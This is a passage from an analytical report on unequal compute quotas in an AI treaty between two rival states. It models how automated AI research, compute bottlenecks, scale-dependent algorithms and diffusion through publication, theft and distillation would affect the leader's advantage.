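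Tadepalli estimates the two returns that must both be above 1, one for efficiency and one for the share of research tasks AI can do. The efficiency return compares growth in research output per unit of compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07.

Tadepalli derives a capability return of 3.45 from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work that only humans could do before, if long tasks are as common in AI research as in the 96 test tasks used for the estimate. That is quite a strong assumption, since the test tasks are mostly self-contained, unlike many real research projects.

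Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56 percent of draws and the capability return in 85 percent, so an estimate based on only one of them overstates the chance of an acceleration. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat the 49 percent as a probability.

Efficiency is the more likely bottleneck because its return is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws. It is also the number researchers know least well. Estimates of its growth in Tadepalli's four sources range from 9 percent to more than threefold a year. Knowing the true figure would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop first.

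### What permitted models could still do

A cap on compute doesn't stop this loop. Both states may still use their existing models for research, and better algorithms let them train stronger models on the same chips. They can also move compute from customers to research. According to OpenAI figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. A treaty that fixes each side's total compute doesn't prevent such a shift.

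Freezing compute might leave AI progress at roughly 0.7 to 1.2 times its rate before AI began to help with research. Suppose, as Forethought does, that compute growth supplied half of past progress and software the other half. If AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and compute growth still contributes 0.5, software must contribute 1.2, which would remain after a freeze. METR's staff would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times the old rate. If AI is again responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration, a freeze would leave about 0.7. Both figures assume that software research can keep its pace without a growing supply of chips.

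A treaty could go further and forbid the training of any new model. Existing models would still do research at their present level, but their discoveries would no longer lead to better AI researchers. In the simple growth model, the ratio of the two sides' accumulated discoveries then settles at q^r, where q is the quota ratio. If q is 1.2, that is 1.24 when r is 1.2, and 1.58 when r is as high as 2.5. The lead still grows as before. Both sides would also accumulate unused methods that they could use to train new models as soon as the ban ended.

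Even a ban on training doesn't completely stop AI from speeding up AI research. Tadepalli points out that automated research depends on the compute used to run models, so any trick that lets an existing model run on less compute allows more AI researchers to run within the same quota. In Tadepalli's model, this can't sustain an acceleration by itself, because the tasks that only humans can do would increasingly hold research back. It could still matter for a few years.

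Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress should target efficiency. At the central estimate, cutting the efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. This looks impractical as a treaty term because algorithms are hard to inspect and estimates of the return range so widely, from 0.45 to 2.52, that nobody could tell whether a 6 percent cut had worked.

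### What the estimates imply for the gap

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of r, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The next table shows the gap formula's results for these and the other estimates, using a quota ratio of 1.2, λ = 0.5 and the same assumptions as before.

| Estimate | r | Gap at 10-fold follower improvement | At 1,000-fold | Eventually |
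|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.4 |
| Tadepalli, central | 1.07 | 1.26 | 2.1 | no limit below the software ceiling |
| Forethought, median | 1.2 | 1.28 | 2.5 | no limit below the software ceiling |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.35 | 8.2 | no limit below the software ceiling |
| Tadepalli, high end | 2.52 | 1.40 | 40 | no limit below the software ceiling |

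The evidence doesn't rule out any of these rows, so a 20 percent compute edge could produce a software gap that never exceeds 1.2 or one that reaches 40. The central estimates of r for AI research as a whole, 1.07 and 1.2, imply a gap of 2 to 2.5 after a thousandfold improvement. A follower would notice a gap that size, but it is much smaller than today's tenfold differences in compute. The large gaps require r to stay near 2 or above for a long time, but Forethought expects r to fall as software improves.

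The formula also assumes that compute is useful only for running AI researchers. In Forethought's model, experiments supply half of the research input, so extra compute increases both halves while better software increases only one. When r is below 1, this squares the eventual gap. With the chess estimate, the eventual gap rises from 2.4 to 5.9, although the gap after a thousandfold improvement is still only 1.7. With all of Forethought's median values, the gap after a thousandfold improvement is 2.7 instead of 2.5.

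The timing of a thousandfold improvement is just as uncertain. If software improves threefold a year, it takes a little over six years, and the leader is then about seven months ahead. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, on a broader measure that also counts gains in capability. With its median eightfold speed-up after full automation, the ten doublings needed would take between three and four months. The leader would then be about ten days ahead, with software roughly two and a half times as efficient as the follower's.

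## Experiments and training scale as brakes

Most of those figures are based on the assumption that a growing population of AI researchers can test its ideas as fast as it has them. This may be false under a fixed compute quota. AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, and better software may let the same chips run many more researchers without a similar increase in experiments. Suppose a state has 100 units of compute and uses half for researchers and half for experiments. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the first 50 units will run ten times as many researchers. But if a useful experiment is still a training run of the same size, the other 50 units will run no more experiments than before, and each researcher will get a tenth as many.

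Experiments already take most of the compute that labs spend on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs the other 10 percent. But automated researchers could soon be plentiful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once models reach expert level at today's running costs. The paper, written by a group that includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, describes the evidence as mixed on whether compute would then hold research back.

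### A ceiling on research speed

Economists describe shortages of this kind with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. It shows how much two inputs produce together when one can partly stand in for the other:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. ρ describes how easily labour replaces compute. Economists often report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however much labour is added.

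Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through an example with equal weights and ρ = −0.2. Start with one unit of each input, so that F is 1. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress 32 times as fast as today, and no faster. The same formula gives these speeds for other amounts of labour:

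| Research labour, with compute fixed | Speed at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

With ten times the labour, the columns hardly differ, so a shortage of experiments would be hard to detect in the early years of a treaty. The ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If the follower's ceiling is 32, a leader with 20 percent more compute would have a ceiling of 38. If parallel research effort has an elasticity of 0.5, the leader's ceiling would instead be about 9.5 percent higher than the follower's.

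### Two estimates that disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 to examine how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A lab that can easily replace people with compute should shift strongly towards compute when compute gets relatively cheaper.

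The first specification uses research compute as the input and estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, and estimates σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

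The two specifications give opposite answers from the same spending data. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If they had needed compute and staff in fixed proportions, the falling price would have left more of the budget for staff, so the first specification implies that compute was replacing people. But leading training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to staff. Labs that spend a growing share on something whose price is rising probably can't do without it, so the second specification indicates that compute and staff are complements.

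The data can't show which specification is right, because that depends on how large an experiment has to be. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates of σ still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but may not if it changed over the decade. The second estimate is more sensitive to such a change. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, just below 1, which implies a ceiling, though with equal weights that ceiling is more than 300 times today's speed. Both later joined Cunningham's group, whose paper calls their findings inconclusive.

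Chan and colleagues also consider it an open question whether experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow. If a frozen quota keeps both states from enlarging their biggest runs, experiments near that size won't need more compute over time. Researchers may still be short of experiments, but the total number they can run stops falling.

### The case against a tight ceiling

Forethought replied to Epoch AI's bottleneck argument before Whitfill and Wu published. Epoch AI had used an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which implies a top speed of about six times today's.

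Forethought's first objection is that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research could raise it by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Experiments may also come to need less compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the input assumed to be fixed would grow.

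A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count. Forethought replies that the number of these experiments the world's chips could run has been falling for ten years, because training runs grew faster than the stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good argument against a very tight ceiling. It is weaker if the larger training runs caused part of that progress, because a cap would remove that contribution.

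Forethought also considers a top speed of six or even thirty times implausibly low, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the code. It estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute makes little difference until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. The range is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought presents the piece as a rough note.

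Newer evidence supports the claim that better judgement saves compute, at least on small problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight research problems and 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate AI system, the same for all participants, wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less compute (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this saving has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

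At that rate, a month's progress in judgement is worth more than a 20 percent edge in experiment compute. The comparison is loose, because the test measures how soon one chip produces a result, while a larger quota allows more chips to run in parallel. Thinking longer between experiments also seemed to help. An older model, Opus 5.0, became 1.38 times as efficient at 53 percent higher cost, but the uncertainty interval includes no improvement. The extra thinking would also use up part of a quota on total compute.

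The savings may not carry over to frontier research. When the models used the whole budget, the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, so better judgement mainly got them to a good answer sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the savings roughly halved. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a fundamentally new component.

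### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A shortage of experiments slows discovery. A limit on the size of training runs can also make a discovery less useful, because some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with the size of the run.

A February 2026 essay from Epoch AI illustrates this with experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the Transformer in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold from the LSTM to modern methods. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

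If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from two inventions whose benefits grew with training scale. Estimates of r that credit all past progress to research effort would then be too high. A cap that stops training runs from growing would also stop those benefits from growing, so software progress would slow even if researchers worked as productively as before. However, the same essay is the source of the tenfold-a-year estimate of software progress, which pushes r back up. The essay concludes that runaway software progress is less likely on balance, and gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement within a year. Forethought gives 10 to 40 percent for nearly the same event, so the two forecasts differ less than the arguments behind them.

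The evidence for scale-dependence is limited. Gundlach's largest runs used about 10^18 operations, and the 20,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead. In the year before the essay, models improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. A state under a cap could keep improving its data.

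In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues turn scale-dependence into a simple model. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, C = A × T. In their extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until training compute grows. Suppose the follower's largest run uses 100 units and the leader's uses 120. Once both have good enough algorithms, the follower is stuck at 10,000 and the leader at 14,400. The gap in capability settles at 1.44, and the lead has no length in months at all, because the follower can never reach the leader's level while the quotas stay frozen. The earlier clock result assumed that both states follow the same path, and here the follower's path ends sooner.

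The effect looks milder in Gundlach's measurements. Between the two run sizes above, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.42. At that rate, a run 20 percent larger gains about 8 percent more from the same algorithm, so its effective training compute is about 1.3 times as large.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way around the limit. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Under a lasting cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. How much they would find is unknown, since no leading lab has had to work this way for long.

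### What small budgets have produced

Past discoveries give some idea of how much compute invention needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 innovations that the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in the main stage of training. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations across every model the researchers trained for it, and the speed of the hardware they used. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only brief tests, though sometimes on many chips.

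Barnett then asked which of these innovations would have fitted under hypothetical caps:

- A limit on total operations, set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, would have allowed about half.
- A limit on hardware, set at eight H100 chips, would also have allowed about half.

The original Transformer would have passed the hardware test easily, since its inventors used hardware with about 1 percent of the speed of eight H100s. ZeRO, a method for spreading the memory needs of a large training run over many chips, would have failed because its developers used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

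These caps are far smaller than any quota a major power would accept. The compute used to develop new innovations has been growing by a factor of 2 to 2.5 a year, and if that continues, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett notes that this is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025. Both rivals would therefore have enough compute for many such discoveries, and a 20 percent edge would affect how many attempts each could make at once more than which ideas each could test.

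The catalogue probably understates how much compute research takes, because it counts published successes and leaves out failed attempts and the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Epoch AI's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Barnett also left out methods applied after the main training and anything that closed labs kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so the caps might have allowed more than half of the catalogued innovations.

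### How scarce experiments change the gap

Whitfill and Wu's growth equation shows what a tight compute limit would mean for two rivals. Suppose AI systems do all the research and are so numerous that only experiments hold them back. Extra researchers then add nothing, research effort is proportional to K, and software efficiency follows

dA/dt = k · K^λ · A^(1−β).

This is the earlier growth equation without the feedback from better software to more research labour. A^β now rises linearly, with a slope proportional to K^λ, so the gap settles at q^r, the same limit as under a ban on training new models. The next table gives an illustrative comparison with the earlier case in which AI labour alone sets the pace, again using a quota ratio of 1.2, λ = 0.5, an equal start and no diffusion.

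| Returns to research (r) | Gap at 1,000-fold follower improvement, AI labour sets the pace | Same stage, experiments set the pace | Eventually, experiments set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 1.07 | 2.1 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 1.89 | 8.2 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| 2.52 | 40 | 1.41 | 1.58 |

When experiments are scarce, the largest gaps disappear and r makes little difference. Even at the highest estimate of r, the leader's software is less than 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's.

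The lead in months keeps growing even as the gap in software efficiency shrinks, because the leader is still 9.5 percent faster at every stage. After five years it is 5.7 months ahead. If r is 1.2 and the follower's first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, each later doubling takes 33 percent longer than the one before, and the follower needs about twelve and a half years for a thousandfold improvement. The leader gets there 13 months earlier, although its software is never as much as 1.25 times as efficient as the follower's at the same date. Scarce experiments should therefore reassure a follower that fears being outnumbered, but not one that fears reaching the same efficiency later.

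These results depend on experiments continuing to need a lot of compute. If the compute they need falls in step with improvements in software, as Forethought expects, both inputs grow together and the first column of gaps applies again, whatever the value of σ. In an intermediate case, where software has to become four times as efficient to halve the compute an experiment needs, the gap at r = 1.2 levels off at 1.7. A negotiator may therefore find it more useful to know how much compute a convincing experiment needs than to know σ.

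### Researchers outside the quota

A compute quota doesn't limit the number of human researchers, so as long as some research tasks still need them, the leader's advantage in total research effort is smaller than its advantage in allotted compute.

Tadepalli's model can estimate the size of this effect. It holds the human staff and the compute for running AI researchers fixed, and combines the tasks that people and AI can do with an elasticity of 0.61. Suppose two states have equally large staffs, AI can do 80 percent of the research, and the AI systems supply ten times as much labour as the people. The state with 20 percent more compute then produces 13 percent more research. If that mix lasted five years, its lead would be 3.8 months instead of 5.7.

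If AI labour grew to a hundred times the human contribution while the same 20 percent of the work still needed people, the advantage in research would fall to 6 percent and the five-year lead to 1.8 months. The follower could offset that advantage by employing about 10 percent more researchers. With unlimited AI labour, research output would be only 62 times what the staff could produce alone, and extra compute would not increase it.

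This protection lasts only while research still needs people. As models take over the remaining tasks, research speed again depends more on compute. Tadepalli also considers a wide range for the elasticity, from 0 to 0.83. At the upper end, AI labour replaces human labour more easily, so the leader keeps more of its edge from compute.

### A limit on runs or a limit on the total

Scale-dependence gives treaty designers a reason to treat single training runs separately from total compute. Suppose the leader has a quota of 120 units and the follower has 100, and each state puts a tenth of its quota into its largest training run and half into experiments. The leader's largest run uses 12 units and the follower's uses 10. If a convincing experiment has to be as large as the biggest run, each state can run five. The leader gets a larger model but no more experiments than the follower.

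Suppose a rule also limits every run in both states to 10 units. Both states then get the same benefit from any scale-dependent algorithm, and in Cunningham and colleagues' extreme model the eventual gap in capability falls from 1.44 to nothing. But the leader's larger total still lets it run six full-size experiments to the follower's five, so it may discover things sooner.

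## How the follower catches up

All of these calculations leave out what the states learn from each other. In practice, a follower can use much of what the leader discovers, often within months and with fewer resources than the discovery took. This diffusion is the main factor that limits compounding, and it gets stronger as the lead grows because a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

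### How advances reach a rival

The easiest way for a follower to catch up is to learn from what other labs publish and release, which a compute cap doesn't affect. Labs still publish papers, and even a lab that keeps its methods secret reveals something when it releases a model. AI Futures Project notes that rivals learn by reading the model card, the document that describes a new system, and by talking to the model. Just knowing that a method works saves a follower from searching elsewhere.

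Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. Companies keep luring their competitors' best researchers with higher salaries and then asking them for technical secrets. This probably works better between two American labs than between an American and a Chinese one, and either government could restrict it further without breaching a cap.

A follower can steal ideas or a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Stolen weights would be more useful to the thief under a cap that left the leader only a modest compute advantage than they are now. A Chinese lab that stole an American model today could run far fewer copies of it than its American owner. With quotas of 120 for the US and 100 for China, it could run five copies for every six the owner could run.

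Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs do this by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies and collecting the answers. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares labs from building their own training data. Anthropic sells the models in question, so it has an interest in stopping the practice. It argues that tighter chip controls would help because distillation takes a minimum amount of compute. A follower with a quota nearly as large as the leader's would easily have that minimum. Under a cap, the follower could therefore keep distilling as long as the leader sold access to its best models and failed to detect the copying.

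The follower currently gains little from the leader's open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed and the strongest open-weight model is Chinese. A treaty might also ban the release of powerful models' weights to keep them from terrorists or criminals, and then neither side could catch up this way.

Rivals can soon match a model even if its developer withholds it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that about five months later the Chinese company Zhipu had an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities. Zhipu may have developed these abilities through its own research,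 by learning from other American models, or both.

### A lead that stops growing

Suppose that diffusion removes a share δ of the lead each month, and that quotas are frozen. The leader still pulls away by q^λ − 1 months for every month that passes. If L is the lead, then

dL/dt = (q^λ − 1) − δL

and L stops growing when the two terms are equal, at

L = (q^λ − 1)/δ.

With a quota ratio of 1.2, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.095 ÷ 0.1, or about one month. L is measured in months of the follower's unaided work, so with continued copying the follower would reach the leader's current level slightly sooner. The table gives the lead in months for other values of δ, again as an illustration that assumes an equal start.

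| Share of the lead removed each month (δ) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 19 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 11.5 | no limit |

As δ falls towards zero, the lead's limit rises without bound, but the lead takes longer to approach it. At δ = 0.1 the lead gets halfway to its limit in seven months, and at δ = 0.01 in almost six years. A very slow leak therefore barely helps the follower during a treaty of ordinary length. In the first year, even a 5 percent leak makes the lead only about a week shorter than it would be with no leak.

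A bounded lead also keeps the gap in software efficiency small if software improves at a steady pace. With a one-month lead, the leader's software is 9 percent more efficient if the follower's would improve threefold a year by its own efforts, and 20 percent more efficient if it would improve tenfold. Without diffusion, the same quotas made the leader's software 1.7 and 3.0 times as efficient as the follower's after five years, respectively.

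Diffusion matters even more when one side starts ahead. If the follower begins six months behind and δ is 0.1, the lead shrinks to 2.5 months after one year and 1.4 after two, even though the leader has the larger quota throughout. If δ is 0.01, the lead grows to 7.6 months after five years. If δ is 0.016, the lead stays at six months because the leader's extra speed exactly offsets what the follower copies.

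The equation assumes that only the follower learns, since a leader on a single path has nothing to gain from a state behind it. Real research has many branches, so the leader can learn from the follower too. AI Futures Project describes American and Chinese labs as constantly taking ideas from each other. Because some of this diffusion speeds up both sides without changing the lead, δ should count only the follower's net gain.

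### Real lags in late 2026

Open-weight models are a convenient way to measure how quickly followers catch up, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

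Earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

Epoch AI estimates that the lag on its general capability index has averaged four months since January 2026, up from its previous estimate of three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

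The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks may understate the lag.

The lag between companies is only a rough measure of diffusion, because it also depends on how much compute each company has, how well it does its own research and when it chooses to release a model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon is not short of chips or cut off from American research, so its lag must have other causes. Leading labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which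 case the true lag is longer.

These lags also arose under an advantage much larger than 20 percent, since the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. A lag of only a few months at that ratio could mean diffusion is fast, but compute has also been growing quickly, which by itself limits the lead.

The model can separate these two effects, at least approximately. When compute grows at a steady rate g, the lead with diffusion settles at

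(1/λg) · ln[q^λ(λg + δ) / (λg + δq^λ)].

With δ = 0 this reduces to the earlier limit of (ln q)/g. Solving it for δ gives the rate of diffusion that would produce an observed lag. The next table shows that rate for compute ratios of 3.5 (Parrack's figure for individual labs) and 7 (the national ratio). It assumes λ = 0.5 and compute that doubles every six months. The other columns show the limit on the lead if the same δ held under frozen quotas of 1.2 to 1.

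| Observed lag | δ at a ratio of 3.5 | Limit under the cap | δ at a ratio of 7 | Limit under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 0.9 months | 17% | 0.6 months |
| 6 months | 3.4% | 2.8 months | 6.5% | 1.5 months |
| 9 months | 0.9% | 11 months | 3.1% | 3.1 months |

Estimates of δ range from about 1 to 17 percent a month, so 10 percent (δ = 0.1) is plausible but optimistic for the follower. It fits the three-month lag on public benchmarks. Wang's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag between the two countries implies a δ of 1 to 6 percent. In most of these cases, a 20 percent compute edge would give a lead of three months or less, even under a permanent freeze. The exception is the nine-month lag at a ratio of 3.5, which growing compute explains almost completely. Diffusion would then be slow, and the lead under frozen quotas would reach 4.5 months after five years, compared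 with 5.7 months without diffusion.

### What could choke diffusion

These rates come from a period when labs sold their best models to almost anyone and researchers changed jobs freely. A follower that accepts a smaller quota because it expects to keep copying is relying on access the leader could partly cut off. If δ were 0.1 for the first years of a treaty and then fell to zero, the lead would grow from about one month to 4.4 months over the next three years.

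Military value is the most obvious reason for the leader to do this. Anthropic wants Congress to make distillation attacks clearly illegal and to help American labs share information about them. The lead of 12 to 24 months that it hopes for also depends on cutting off China's access to smuggled and rented chips, so we can't tell from that figure how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation alone.

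Secrecy also slows the leader's own research. AI Futures Project points out that if a government moved researchers to a secure military base and banned their phones, many would quit. A leader with a small quota edge can't absorb much of this slowdown. At λ = 0.5, security rules that slowed its research by about 9 percent would cancel the 20 percent edge they were meant to protect. The United States today has many times China's compute, so it could absorb a much larger slowdown.

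AI-run research could slow diffusion without any new security rules. If a lab's own AI systems make most of its discoveries and use them to improve models the lab keeps for itself, competitors have fewer papers to read, fewer people to hire and no outputs to distil. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a related advantage that closed labs may gain by continually training their models on user feedback. A competitor can copy the technique but doesn't have the same users.

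Research would also speed up, but papers and job moves would still take months. If software doubled in efficiency every ten days, a one-month lead would be a gap of more than sevenfold. A steady δ can therefore limit the lead in time without limiting the gap in efficiency. But the follower would also have AI researchers to study the leader's models and reconstruct its methods, and Anthropic says Chinese labs already use American models to speed up their research. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

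Some know-how is hard to transfer even when nobody hides it. An outsider can memorise a new architecture, but not a huge library of training tasks or software written for one company's chips. Algorithms that depend on scale are also of limited use to a follower that can't run them at full size. With a quota ratio of 1.2, this should be a smaller obstacle than it is now, because both states would have large clusters on which to learn the same lessons.

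### Total research transparency

Plan A, a proposal by AI Futures Project, would deliberately keep diffusion fast by making AI research public, so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the frontier. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo names "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time, and contrasts it with projects that keep their research secret.

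As Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes it, everyone could see roughly anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and so would customer data.

Disclosure would also serve purposes besides helping the follower catch up. Outside scientists could check whether a model was safe without having to guess what to ask its developer, and each government could more easily see whether the other was keeping to the agreement. Companies would have less reason to race for a new algorithm if their competitors received it the same day.

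The plan's designers very roughly estimate that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak out under total transparency. The figure falls to 47 percent if researchers and auditors work inside a secure area that releases only filtered reports, and to 14 percent if nobody may leave or communicate with the outside. Some progress wouldn't leak even under total transparency, partly because large datasets would stay in the data centres.

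These figures are shares of progress, so they don't convert directly into δ. Suppose, for illustration, that the follower immediately receives that share of every advance that would put the leader further ahead, and never learns the rest. With quotas frozen at 1.2 to 1 and λ = 0.5, the lead after five years is 1.9 months under total transparency, 3.0 under the filtered version and 4.9 under the strictest one, compared with 5.7 with no diffusion. The lead under total transparency would be shorter if the remaining third of each advance also spread slowly.

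Most of the losses would fall on the leader. According to Planned Obsolescence, governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Its author likes the idea but thinks a narrower system of outside audits is more likely. If the deal later collapsed, dozens of labs might be able to resume the race from the frontier, instead of two or three.

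The main safety objection to publication is that it helps everyone, including a secret project that is breaking the treaty. In one episode of the scenario, a company finds a promising route to continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning on the job, and AI Futures Project concedes that the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Some critics go further and argue that if researchers published an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, restrictions on large data centres would no longer help. These critics want governments to restrict AI research as they restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons.

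The designers reply first that a covert project would have the ideas but very little compute. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that a state hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one version of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while legal research has about 100 million. With λ = 0.5, that 200-fold difference would make legal research 14 times as fast as covert research.

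The participating states would also try to leave less for a covert project to copy. They would steer AI progress towards larger training runs and towards algorithmic advances that are hard to pass on. They could discuss a dangerous line of research while it was still at an early stage and agree to ban it.

Their last argument is that secrecy would work poorly anyway. Researchers can carry many algorithms out in their heads, and either government could still covertly use a secret that both shared. This is a good argument against having the two states inspect each other's labs but publish nothing. It is less convincing against a ban on the research itself, which would leave fewer secrets to steal.

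The dispute depends mostly on how much a single discovery can reduce the compute needed. A 200-fold shortage of compute is a strong safeguard against steady improvements of a few-fold a year, but both it and the estimate of more than a decade would fail if one breakthrough cut the compute needed by a factor of a thousand. The designers disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan, and they describe their modelling as quite uncertain.

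Steering progress towards compute would also make transparency help the follower less. In a treaty with unequal quotas and no shared ceiling on capability, a follower with every published algorithm would still have smaller training runs. If algorithms barely improved, it would lag the leader by however long its quota took to grow 20 percent, and if quotas were frozen, it would never reach the leader's level.

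## AI-assisted chip design and the unit in which quotas are counted

A frozen quota holds a state's computing power constant only if the treaty counts computing power. If it counts chips or electricity, a state can stay within its quota and still gain compute by installing better chips, which its AI models can help design. Negotiators can largely prevent this by setting quotas in units of computing power.

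Published treaty proposals set quotas in different units. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists some that limit total arithmetic operations and others that limit operations per second or the number of H100 chips.

### One better chip under four units

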